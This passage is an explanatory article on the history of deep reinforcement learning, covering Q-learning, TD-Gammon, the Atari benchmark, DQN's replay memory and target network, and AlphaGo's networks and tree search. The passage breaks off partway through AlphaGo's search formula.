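# Deep reinforcement learning on Atari games and Go: what the two benchmarks showed and why they shaped the field

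## Background: reinforcement learning, Atari games and Go before 2013

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, and stores what it has learned in a neural network with many layers. The field took its present shape between 2013 and 2017, when DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, published two lines of work. One program learned from the picture on the screen to play dozens of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Another, AlphaGo, beat the strongest human players of Go, a board game that originated in China. Other researchers then used Atari games and Go to test their own methods.

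Most of what this research built on existed before 2013. Reinforcement learning had a settled mathematical theory and one celebrated success in backgammon. A group in Alberta had turned Atari games into a test for learning programs. Go programs had improved quickly since 2006 but were still much weaker than the best professionals.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes decisions) acts on an environment, such as a console running a game. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and then receives a number (the reward) and the next state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first paper on DeepMind's Atari program, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues defined the actions as joystick commands and the reward as the change in the game's score. A single screen does not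 fully describe the situation, since a still picture of a ball, for example, does not show which way it is moving, so they defined the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The sum is the discounted return:

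$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function estimates the return to expect from a state. A Q-function does the same for each action separately: Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The optimal Q-function, written with a star, assumes the best possible play afterwards. An agent that knew it would need no further planning, because it could simply take the action with the highest number. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

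$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state *s′*, discounted by a factor γ and averaged over the possible next states. If an action earns 1 point, γ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, the first action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

Q-learning turns this equation into a procedure. The program starts with arbitrary estimates, plays, and after each step moves its estimate for the action it took a little towards the right-hand side of the equation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random so that it keeps trying other actions. Q-learning needs no model of how the game works, and it is "off-policy", meaning that it learns about the best policy while following a somewhat different one.

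When there are few states, a table can hold the estimates. An Atari screen has 160 × 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, which allows far too many possibilities to list in a table. A table also can't use the estimate for one state to improve the estimates for similar states. The usual remedy is function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights. A linear formula multiplies each feature of the state by a weight and adds up the results, so someone has to design good features first, whereas a neural network can learn its own features.

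### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates the outcome of a backgammon game from the current position. The network learned by self-play, choosing the moves for both sides and always picking the one that led to the position it rated best for the player to move. After each move, the temporal difference rule shifted the earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. The weights started out random, and the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

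Given only the positions of the checkers, a TD-Gammon network with 40 hidden units reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. The versions that made TD-Gammon famous also received Neurogammon's hand-designed features and, from version 2.0, used a short lookahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Mnih and colleagues later wrote that the program learned entirely by reinforcement learning and self-play and reached a superhuman level. Both claims are somewhat overstated, although Kit Woolsey, then among the world's top players, rated the program's positional judgement above his own, and experts changed how they played several opening rolls after seeing its analysis.

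The recipe did not travel well. Attempts to apply it to chess, Go and checkers did worse, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. The Go attempts give an idea of the gap. According to Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a self-play network from 1994 beat a simplistic hand-written program, Wally, and its successor NeuroGo reached about 13 kyu on the full board with the help of search. (Amateur Go grades count down through the kyu ranks to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan; 13 kyu is a modest club player.)

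Tesauro pointed to the dice to explain why backgammon was easier. They push self-play into a wide variety of positions, whereas a program playing itself at a game without chance may keep visiting a narrow set of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works against itself. Dice also help even random games to end, so the program eventually receives a reward. And they make the true value of a position change smoothly, since a small change on the board makes a small change in the odds.

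Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, doubted that the learning rule mattered much. They started with a similar network whose weights were all zero and repeatedly added random noise to make a mutant, played the two against each other, and moved the weights 5% of the way towards the mutant if it won clearly enough. After about 100,000 rounds, their best players won about 45% of games against PUBEVAL, a strong public program. They credited this to self-play and to the fact that the result of a backgammon game stays in doubt until late. They did not claim to match the finished TD-Gammon, and critics found their players much weaker than even its 1992 networks, so the experiment doesn't settle how much the learning rule contributed at master level. Still, it makes TD-Gammon hard to treat as clear evidence for reinforcement learning in general.

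### Why neural networks and Q-learning seemed a bad match

There was also a theoretical worry. Researchers had shown that Q-learning could diverge when a non-linear function such as a neural network supplied the estimates, so that the estimates grew without limit instead of settling. In ordinary supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), the answers stay fixed, but in Q-learning the target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. If that estimate is too high, the maximum in the Bellman equation selects it, and the update raises the estimate for the state before it. Because all states share the same weights, this can raise the next state's estimate again, and the error can keep growing.

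Most training methods for deep networks also assume independent examples, but successive frames of a game are nearly identical. The agent's behaviour also affects which examples come next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best-rated action is to move left, so its training data come mostly from the left side of the screen. If the best-rated action then becomes moving right, the data shift to the right side too. This feedback can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge.

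Most of the field therefore kept to linear formulas, which had better guarantees of convergence. Neural networks were considered risky, but some people did get them to work. Neural fitted Q-learning, for instance, succeeded on simple control tasks from camera images, but it reprocessed the whole data set at each update, so each update took more computation as the data grew.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

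A benchmark is a shared task with an agreed score and agreed rules for training and testing, so that research groups can compare their results. Reinforcement learning had competitions of this kind, but researchers had written most of the problems, and many of these gave the program a tidy summary of the situation instead of raw images.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) thought that testing on a handful of small problems was a poor way to measure "general competency", the ability to do well across many tasks without tailoring to each. Researchers are tempted to fit their methods to so few problems, and the results don't show how much expert labour each new problem requires. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent practical problems, and created by someone other than the experimenter. The Atari 2600 had more than 500 original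 games, from shooters to puzzles, designed to challenge people.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software built around an Atari emulator. In every game, the program receives a screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in score as its reward. The console produces 60 frames a second, and the emulator could run up to a hundred times faster. It can also save a game and return to it, so a program can try a sequence of actions and then undo it.

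General competency here required only that the learning method work across many games. For each game, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes of play each, then played 500 more with learning switched off. Agents were not tested on games other than the one they had trained on.

To keep researchers from tuning their methods to the test games, the proposal split the games into two sets. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their settings on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then tested on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 eligible titles. Ideally, researchers would run a method on the test games only once, but later Atari research did not follow this practice. The split proved useful in their own experiments, where one of their five ways of describing the screen, which tried to detect objects, did reasonably well on the tuning games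 but much worse on the unseen ones.

All five descriptions served as input to a linear learner that used SARSA(λ), a close relative of Q-learning. Learning beat simple baselines, such as random play or holding down one button, in 40 of the 55 games. No description gave the best results in every game. In Tennis, the best baseline avoided losing points by, in effect, refusing to play. Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, seemed to need far more planning than any of the methods could do.

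Comparing such results across games needs a common scale, since a good score is 30 in Breakout and tens of thousands in Seaquest. The measure that became standard is the human-normalised score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{program score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

On the human-normalized scale, random play gets 0% and the human reference gets 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and a professional game tester 30.5, so a program that scores 16.1 is at 50%. A program that outscores the tester gets more than 100%. Some papers write human level as 1.0 instead, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) shows. The reference scores come from DeepMind's tests, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints them for 26 games.

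Bellemare and colleagues were wary of using human scores as a reference, because people often play without trying to maximise points and bring knowledge of the world that a program lacks. The choice of human also matters a great deal. Their best learner scored 665 in Seaquest. Measured against their human player, a beginner who had never used an Atari and scored 156, its human-normalised score is about 1,160%. Measured against DeepMind's professional, who scored 42,054.7, it is 1.4%. Testing conditions also differed somewhat, with a random score of 108 in Bellemare's tests and 68.4 in DeepMind's. Averages over games can mislead too. One of the five methods had a far higher average than the rest because of Zaxxon alone, and this advantage disappeared when the median was used.

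### Deep Blue and the search tradition

A second tradition in board games relied little on learning. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe its two main parts. A search followed possible moves and replies, averaging 126 million positions a second on the longer searches of the match. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each sequence by adding up the values of about 8,000 features, such as king safety or a rook on an open file. The machine then chose its move by working back from these scores, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself.

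People supplied nearly all of Deep Blue's chess knowledge. The team set most features and weights by hand, with automatic tuning in two places, and grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the design of search plus evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and says that AI researchers turned their attention to Go after the Kasparov match.

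### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround more territory than the opponent, and they capture groups of stones that have no empty point next to them. The rules are simple, but neither the search method nor the kind of evaluation function used in chess programs works well for Go.

Exhaustive search fails in chess and Go because there are too many possible games. With *b* legal moves per position and *d* moves per game, there are roughly *b* to the power *d* possible games. The AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), puts *b* at about 35 and *d* at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10¹²³ games of chess and 10³⁶⁰ of Go. Other estimates differ but lead to the same conclusion. For example, *The Grand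 Challenge of Computer Go*, a survey of the field, gives about 200 moves a turn and 300 turns for Go.

A good evaluation function would reduce the search a program needs, because the program could stop early and judge the position it has reached. Chess programs can judge positions fairly well by counting pieces. In Go, programs that relied on the best evaluation formulas played like beginners, because a player often gains a lead in territory by accepting a weaker strategic position, and a stone can decide a fight hundreds of moves after it is played.

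Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, got around the missing formula. To judge a position, the program plays random games from it to the end and counts the wins. It keeps the results in a tree of positions that starts from the current one, and it repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Descent: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it leaves the tree.
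2. Roll-out: from there it plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Update: it adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position it passed on the way down.
4. Growth: it adds the first new position of the roll-out to the tree.

The score in the first step has to balance moves that look good against moves with few trials. The UCT rule, from 2006, adds a bonus to each move's winning rate:

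$$\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here *W* is the number of wins after move *a*, *N*(*s*, *a*) the number of times the program has tried that move, *N*(*s*) the total number of tries from the position, and *C* a constant. If *C* = 1 and the program has tried two moves, one with 60 wins in 100 tries and the other with 5 in 10, the first scores about 0.82 and the second about 1.19, so the program tries the second next. As a move is tried more often, its bonus shrinks and its score depends mostly on its winning rate. UCT finds the best move given enough simulations, but that may take far more than any computer can run.

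The method also works outside Go. Bellemare and colleagues ran it on Atari games, using the emulator to simulate the future. Together with a simpler search, it beat every learner and baseline in 49 of 55 games. However, it took about 15 seconds to choose each action, while real-time play required 12 actions a second.

The new method greatly improved Go programs. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the best classical programs had ranked at 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. Within a few years of the new method, the program Zen ranked at 4 dan amateur, in the top 5% of roughly 30,000 ranked players. Part of the improvement came from patterns that programs extracted from expert games to guide the search. In 2009 a program beat a top professional in an even game on a small 9 × 9 board. On the full board, programs still needed free stones at the start to compete with professionals.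 Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap in 2013, and a year later it lost an even match to a strong German amateur.

In late 2014, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, well below the top professionals. Maddison and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, DeepMind and Google Brain, reported that a neural network could supply some of the judgement these programs lacked. Plaat recalls that games researchers had widely thought such networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful. Maddison's network had 12 layers and learned to predict the next move from about 27 million positions in games played on the KGS Go server. It matched the human player's move 55% of the time, about as often as a 6-dan amateur on the same task.

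Playing its first choice without search, the network won 97% of games against GnuGo, a traditional program. It was roughly even with Pachi, a leading Monte Carlo program, when Pachi had 10,000 roll-outs a move, and won 11% of games when Pachi had 100,000. The network had learned by imitating people, without reinforcement learning. Combined with a tree search of 100,000 roll-outs a move, it beat the network alone in 87% of games.

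## Demonstration on many games: the deep Q-network

DeepMind used the deep Q-network (DQN) to show that one learning method could handle many Atari games. Mnih and colleagues tested the original version on seven games in 2013 and a revised version on 49 in 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Both versions use Q-learning with a convolutional neural network in place of a table, a combination that most of the field had avoided as unstable. Few of the parts were new. Q-learning dates from 1989, and the replay memory described below comes from work on robots in the early 1990s. DeepMind combined them in a way that stayed stable on raw screen images, with the same settings for almost every game.

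### From the screen to the joystick

DQN first shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 × 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent ones. This gives the network 28,224 numbers as input, compared with about 100,000 in a single full-colour frame. The stack shows which way a ball is moving, but it doesn't show anything that left the screen before those four frames.

The 2015 version adds a step before the shrinking. The console can draw only a few objects at once, so some games show certain objects on odd frames and others on even frames. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, gives the ghosts in Pac-Man as an example. To stop objects from vanishing, the program compares each frame with the previous one and keeps the larger value for each pixel.

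The program chooses an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and repeats it on the three frames in between. Running the emulator takes much less computing than running the network, so skipping frames allows nearly four times as much play in the same time.

The four stacked images then go into the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects the edge of a brick in one corner will detect it anywhere. In the 2015 network, the first layer has 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels. Two more convolutional layers follow, with 64 filters each, and then a layer of 512 units that combines information from the whole screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the total as about 1.5 million weights. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional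 layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a layer of 256 units.

The network outputs one Q-value for each joystick action that the game allows (between 4 and 18), so a single run is enough to find the best action. Some earlier designs took the action as an input and returned a single value, so a program had to run the network once per action.

The program picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value, a rule called "ε-greedy". At the start of training ε is 1, so play is entirely random. Over the first million frames ε falls steadily to 0.1, where it stays for the rest of training. In tests ε is 0.05.

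### Learning from stored play

After each action, the program stores a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. It keeps the latest million records, which at 15 decisions a second is about 18 hours of play. To learn, it draws 32 records at random from this replay memory and adjusts the weights to fit them.

Replay addresses two of the instabilities that had discouraged researchers from using neural networks. Unlike successive frames, 32 records drawn from 18 hours of play are mostly unrelated. Replay also softens the sudden shifts in training data when the policy changes. If the agent starts to favour the right side of the screen, the memory still holds plenty of play from the left. Another benefit is that the program can learn from each record more than once. Because most records come from older versions of the policy, the learning rule has to be off-policy,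 as Q-learning is.

For each record, the program calculates a target from the Bellman equation:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

Here γ is 0.99. If the game ended at that step, the target is just *r*. The program then changes the weights a little to reduce the squared gap between the target and its own estimate, (*y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))².

In 2013 a single network supplied both the estimate and the target, so every update that changed the estimate also changed the target. The 2015 version added a second copy of the network, the target network, used only to supply the Q̂ in the formula. It stays frozen while the main network learns, and at regular intervals the program copies the main network's current weights into it. The interval is 10,000 steps according to *CNNs and Deep Q Learning* (Tan and Brunskill, 2018). Errors can still feed back into the targets, but with a delay, and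 between copies the main network learns from fixed targets, much as in supervised learning.

During training, the program also replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. Without this clipping, a learning rate suited to games that award one point at a time would be much too high for games that award hundreds. The drawback is that the program cannot distinguish small rewards from large ones, so training does not favor going after the large ones first. The 2015 version also limits the error *y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*) to the range −1 to 1 and, in games with a life counter, treats the loss of a life as the end of the game. The published results are the actual game scores, without clipping.

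### One update in numbers

Suppose the game is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In the current situation the network gives 2.0 for moving left, 1.7 for staying put and 1.5 for moving right. The paddle moves left and the ball breaks a brick worth 7 points, which clipping turns into a reward of 1. For the next situation, the target network gives 2.1, 2.4 and 1.8 for the same three actions. The highest is 2.4, so the target is

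$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 2.4 = 3.376$$

The estimate was 2.0, so the error is 1.376, which the program clips to 1. It then adjusts the weights so that the estimate for moving left rises slightly, say to 2.01.

Because the same weights produce both sets of estimates, the update may also raise the main network's best value for the next situation, say from 2.4 to 2.42. If the main network supplied the targets, the new target would be 1 + 0.99 × 2.42, about 3.396. The estimate has gone up by 0.01 and the target by 0.02, so the gap has widened. If this repeats often enough, the estimates grow without limit. The frozen copy keeps the target at 3.376, so the estimate can reach it.

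The target network does not remove another error, which comes from the maximum itself. Suppose that all three actions in the next situation are really worth 2.1. The estimates of 2.1, 2.4 and 1.8 are then right on average, but the formula picks out the 2.4, and the target ends up about 0.3 too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved a general version of this. If *m* actions have the same true value, and the estimates are correct on average with a mean squared error of *C*, the highest estimate is too high by at least

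$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

In the example *C* is 0.06, so by the formula the overestimate is at least 0.17, whatever the source of the errors. The same researchers found that DQN substantially overestimated future rewards in some Atari games. Their fix, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose the action and the target network to value it. If the main network gave moving left the highest value in the next situation, the target would use 2.1 instead of 2.4. Scores rose on several games, which suggests that the overestimates had been hurting performance.

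### The 2013 results: seven games

The 2013 test covered Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues trained a network on each game for 10 million frames, with the same design and settings except for one change in Space Invaders. The program processed every fourth frame in the other games, but the lasers in Space Invaders blink and never appear in those frames, so there it processed every third.

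Training did not diverge in any of the seven games, though the team had no theoretical guarantee that it would be stable. Average scores fluctuated a lot, because a small change in the weights can lead the program into quite different parts of a game. To get a steadier measure, the team collected a fixed set of game situations before training and tracked the network's highest Q-value in each. The average of these values rose smoothly.

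The table compares DQN's average scores with those of random play, the better of two earlier learning programs that used linear formulas, and an expert human player who had spent about two hours on each game. The last column gives the human-normalised scores calculated from these figures.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear learner | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
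| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

For Beam Rider, for instance, the calculation is

$$100 \times \frac{4092 - 354}{7456 - 354} = 100 \times \frac{3738}{7102} \approx 53\%$$

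Whether DQN scores above or below human level overall depends on how one averages the last column. The mean is about 143%, but the median, which is Beam Rider's score, is 53%. Breakout accounts for 80 of the 143 points, and without it the mean drops to 73%. Capping each score at 100%, so that a big lead in one game cannot make up for a poor result in another, gives a mean of 54%. No single average describes the seven results well, because three are well above human level and three are at 11% or less.

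The comparison with earlier programs depends much less on whether the mean or the median is used. The best linear learner has a mean of 15% and a median of 16%, so DQN is far ahead on either measure. DQN also had less help, because the linear learners subtracted the background from the picture and treated each of the 128 colours as a separate channel. Many Atari games give each type of object its own colour, so this came close to labelling the objects in advance.

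Mnih and colleagues claimed the best result on only six of the seven games, because networks bred by simulated evolution did better on Space Invaders. The evolved networks' best game there scored 1,720, and DQN's best scored 1,075. The evolved networks played the same moves every time, and some got their scores by finding one sequence that exploited a flaw in the game. Mnih and colleagues doubted that such strategies would still work after small random changes. DQN had to cope with some randomness, since one in twenty of its actions was chosen at random even in tests.

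The researchers attributed the poor results in Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for strategies that extend over long periods. They did not test this explanation, and two years later DQN played two of the three games well.

### The 2015 results: 49 games

For the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues used all 49 games for which earlier methods had published results. They trained on each for what they called 50 million frames, counting only the frames on which the program made a decision. Including the skipped frames, the total is 200 million per game, or about 38 days of play at normal speed. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, needed about a week per game on one graphics processor.

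The team chose the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), then kept them fixed for the other 44. This makes the 2015 paper much better evidence of generality than the 2013 one, which used seven games and no separate tuning set, so its settings may have happened to suit those seven. An informal search on five games is less likely to have tailored the program to 44 others, which included boxing, racing and maze games.

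DQN beat the best earlier learning method on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored at least 75% of a professional games tester's score, which was the team's threshold for "human-level". The tester was one person with about two hours' practice on each game, so the tester's score is a rough marker of human ability. Relative to the tester, DQN did best on Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, where its score was close to zero, followed by Private Eye and Gravitar.

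Scores on Space Invaders and Q\*bert rose from around 10% of the human score in 2013 to more than 75% with the new version. Seaquest improved but stayed below 75%. The gains can't be attributed to any one change, because the new version had a larger network, five times as much training and a separate target network, and its scores were compared with a different human reference.

The results on 49 games show that one method can learn to play a wide range of games competently from pixels and the score. The team listed the prior knowledge the method used: the score, the number of available actions (though not what each one does), the number of lives left, and the fact that the input is an image. The team did not have to design features for each game, as researchers often had for earlier systems.

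The recipe produced 49 separate networks, however, each trained from scratch on a single game. Hanna, in lecture slides for a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that the final network from Breakout cannot play Pong, even though both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called DQN "a general purpose learning agent", which is a fair description of the learning procedure but not of any of the trained players. Training all 49 took around five years of game time, and learning one game did not shorten training on the next. Parr puts this first in a list of unsatisfying aspects of the Atari result.

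### The Breakout tunnel and Montezuma's Revenge

In the best-known result from the 2015 paper, DQN had learned after about 600 games of Breakout to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks without further effort from the player. Kumaran and Hassabis described this as a surprisingly far-sighted strategy.

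The network's value estimates suggest how this came about. While the program was clearing the lowest row of bricks in Breakout, the network predicted a future reward of about 17. Just before the ball broke through, the prediction rose to about 21, although the breakthrough had not yet earned any points, and afterwards it went above 23. Similar patterns appeared in Pong. In one example, as the ball approached, the value of moving up towards it stayed high, while the value of moving down fell to −0.9, close to the −1 for losing the point.

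The network had learned to value a position by the rewards that usually follow it. DQN does not look ahead and has no model of how a ball bounces. A breakthrough sometimes happened during ordinary play and led to a run of rewards, and repeated updates passed the value of that run back to the positions that came before it. This can produce behaviour that looks like a plan, as long as the program reaches the reward by chance often enough.

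In Montezuma's Revenge, random exploration rarely earns any points, because the player must first cross ledges, ropes and ladders and avoid an enemy. If only one sequence of ten decisions led to a reward, random play with 18 possible actions would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The odds in real games are better than this, but they still shrink with every extra step. If no reward arrives, all the targets stay near zero and there is no reward to pass back to earlier decisions. Mnih and colleagues described games of this sort as a major challenge for every existing program, and progress on them required other methods.

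### What replay and the target network contributed

High scores do not show which parts of a program earned them. Researchers find out with ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time. In the 2015 paper the team trained DQN on five games with and without replay, and with and without the separate target network. They also tried replacing the convolutional network with a single linear layer while keeping both of the other parts. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, reproduces the scores:

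| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Linear layer with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders were among the games on which the team had chosen its settings. Enduro and River Raid were not.

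Replay made the bigger difference in four of the five games. In Breakout, replay alone raised the score from 3 to 241, while the target network alone raised it to 10. In Seaquest, the target network alone did slightly better than replay alone. Adding the target network to replay raised the score by about 20% in Enduro and more than tripled it in Seaquest.

The last two columns show that when both networks had replay and a target network, the deep network outscored the linear one in every game, by 317 to 3 in Breakout and by 1,089 to 301 in Space Invaders. Brunskill remarks that a deep network alone sometimes did worse than a linear one, and the "neither" column is lower than the linear column in three games. But that comparison is uneven, because the linear version had replay and a target network, as the caption in the *Nature* paper states.

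These figures come from training runs a fifth as long as those in the main experiment. Each is the highest average score that a version reached at any evaluation, so a version that peaked and then collapsed could look as good as one that held steady. The tests also did not vary reward clipping or frame stacking, so they do not show how much those contributed.

Later work found other ways to keep deep Q-learning stable. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, which has no target network and no large replay memory. As *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains, PQN plays many copies of a game in parallel, rescales the signals inside the network (layer normalisation) and uses targets that combine rewards from several steps. On Atari, PQN ran 50 times faster than the traditional DQN set-up and used 26 gigabytes less memory.

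## Demonstration against professional players: AlphaGo

DQN learned each Atari game from the screen and the score, and it never looked ahead. AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2016, knew the rules of Go exactly, so it could play out any line of moves in advance, and its training began with a large collection of human games. It combined several trained parts with a Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network suggested moves, a value network estimated who was winning, and a small, fast policy played the roll-outs. Another policy network, which DeepMind improved by self-play, chose no moves in the matches but produced the games used to train the value network.

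### Learning moves from people, then from self-play

Silver and colleagues trained the first network to imitate human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, had played on the KGS server. They kept a million of these positions for testing. For each position the network gives a probability to every legal move, and training raises the probability of the move that the human chose. The network has 13 layers and receives the board as 48 grids of 19 × 19 numbers. Most record facts that follow directly from the rules, such as the colour of each stone and how many empty points adjoin its group. A few contain Go knowledge, including whether a move wins or escapes a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

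The best version chose the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions. Silver and colleagues compared this with 44.4%, the best result from any other research group, which Clark and Storkey at the University of Edinburgh reported in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). The comparison leaves out DeepMind's own 2014 network, by Maddison and colleagues, which had already reached 55%, so AlphaGo's advance in pure imitation was small.

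The 57.0% version did not play in the matches either, because it was too slow. It had 256 filters per layer and averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match version had 192 filters, used one orientation, and took about 5 milliseconds, with an accuracy of 55.4%. When each network played its preferred moves without search, the slow one won 69% of games against the fast one. Inside AlphaGo's search, the slow one won 5%, because taking longer on each position left time to evaluate fewer of them.

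The second stage starts from a copy of this network and trains it to win. The copy plays whole games against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. The reward is zero until the end, when *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program then changes the weights ρ for every move it made:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

This policy gradient update adjusts the policy directly, whereas Q-learning adjusts estimates of value. The fraction is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen move more likely, and *z* determines whether the weights move that way or the opposite way. If the network had given a move a probability of 20%, the update might raise it to 23% after a win or lower it to 18% after a loss. The update treats every move in the game the same way, so a blunder in a won game also becomes more likely. The method works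 because good moves appear more often in won games, and the noise averages out over many games. DeepMind played 10,000 batches of 128 games, about 1.3 million in all, in one day. Drawing opponents from a pool of earlier versions kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its current version, the danger Tesauro had seen in self-play without dice.

After self-play, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version it had started from. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, running 100,000 roll-outs a move. Silver and colleagues compared this with 11% for earlier networks trained only on human moves. That 11% came from Maddison's network. AlphaGo's own imitation network won 55% against Pachi in a separate tournament, with Pachi set to 400,000 roll-outs, so the jump from 11% to 85% exaggerates the effect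 of self-play. The head-to-head result is a better measure because it compares the same network before and after self-play.

### Why the value network saw one position per game

The value network has almost the same design as the policy networks, but it outputs a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result for the player to move. Maddison and colleagues reported that many researchers thought no program could learn an evaluation function like this for Go.

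DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, and it overfit. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same label, the final result, so a network trained on 200 near-copies can memorise the game and its winner. The squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DQN had a similar problem with successive frames, which it handled by sampling randomly from a replay memory. AlphaGo's solution took more computation, since DeepMind generated more than 30 million new games and trained on only one position from each. This nearly closed the gap, with an error of 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions.

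Each of these games had three phases:

1. The program picked a random move number and played up to that point with the human-trained network, which gives more varied openings.
2. It played one legal move completely at random.
3. It let the self-play network finish the game for both sides, then stored the position after the random move together with the result.

The value network learned to predict the outcome from a given position when the self-play network plays both sides, which approximates the outcome under perfect play. A single evaluation was almost as accurate as averaging 100 roll-outs by the self-play network and used 15,000 times less computation.

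The last part, the fast roll-out policy, is crude by comparison. It is a linear formula over small patterns of stones, trained on 8 million human positions, and it predicts the human move only 24.2% of the time. But it picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, so it can play several games to the end in the time the network takes to choose one move.

### How the search joins them

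AlphaGo's search repeats the cycle of descent, evaluation and update that earlier Monte Carlo programs used. For each move *a* in each position *s* of its tree, it stores a count of visits *N*, an average result *Q*, and a prior probability *P*, which comes from the human-trained policy network. On the way down the tree it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

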